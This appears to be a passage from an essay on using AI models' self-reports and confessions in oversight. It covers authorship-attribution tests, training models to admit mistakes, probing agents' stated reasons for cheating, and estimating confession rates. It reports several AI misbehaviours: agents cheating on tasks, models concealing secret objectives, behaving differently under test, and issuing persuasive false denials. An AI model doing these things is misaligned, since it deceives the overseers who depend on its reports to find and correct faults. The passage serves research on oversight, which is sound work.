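Testers who ask a model whether it wrote a text should include both text it wrote and planted text that someone else wrote. With only one kind, a tester would have missed either Claude Opus 4.5's tendency to claim other people's text or Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to disown its own. A tester with access to the model's activations can also plant an intention, as Lindsey did, to see whether the answer depends on the model's earlier state.

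Planted mistakes are less useful for training. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit only mistakes they had written into its turn, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. The training worked well only when the model also learned to make the mistakes itself.

Overseers should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the supposed cause. If an agent's stated reason for cheating is that its instructions conflicted, overseers can remove the conflict and run the task again, as Ozer and Nti did. If the cheating stops, that does not prove the stated reason was the original cause, but the overseers now have a fix that works. If the cheating continues, the explanation was at best incomplete.

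It helps not to ask a model to predict its future conduct with a number that could incriminate it. Blandfort and Pawar learned almost nothing from asking for such numbers. When they asked which of two situations would produce more of a given behaviour, the answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with what the models did. That is weak, but such comparisons might help someone decide which situations to test first.

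### Whether to rely on reports at all

A sceptic can argue that reports are useless whether or not an overseer can check what the model did. If the overseer can check, the report adds nothing, and if not, the overseer can't know how often the model reports its own misbehaviour. Reports may also do harm, because a fluent and specific denial can persuade people to stop looking.

The first half of this argument is incomplete, because an overseer may be able to check any one session but not all of them. As Barak and colleagues point out, verifying one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for possible problems. An overseer with limited time can therefore use confessions to decide where to look, since there is probably something to find there, and a false confession wastes only one check. Models can also volunteer uncertainties and judgement calls that no log of their actions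 would show.

An overseer can estimate how often a model confesses to misbehaviour by checking a random sample of sessions, but only sessions that involve misbehaviour count towards the estimate. If 10 percent of sessions do, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 of them. With a true confession rate of 50 percent, an estimate based on those 20 could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. If only 1.8 percent of sessions involve misbehaviour, the sample will contain three or four of them, which is too few for a useful estimate.

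Developers can get more cases by provoking misbehaviour in tests, as OpenAI did. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Smyth and colleagues acknowledge of their own benchmark, and its confession rate could change too. The rarer and more serious the misconduct, the more an overseer has to depend on a confession rate measured in tests. In such cases a confession is still worth following up, but a denial is not enough reason to close an investigation or give an agent more access.
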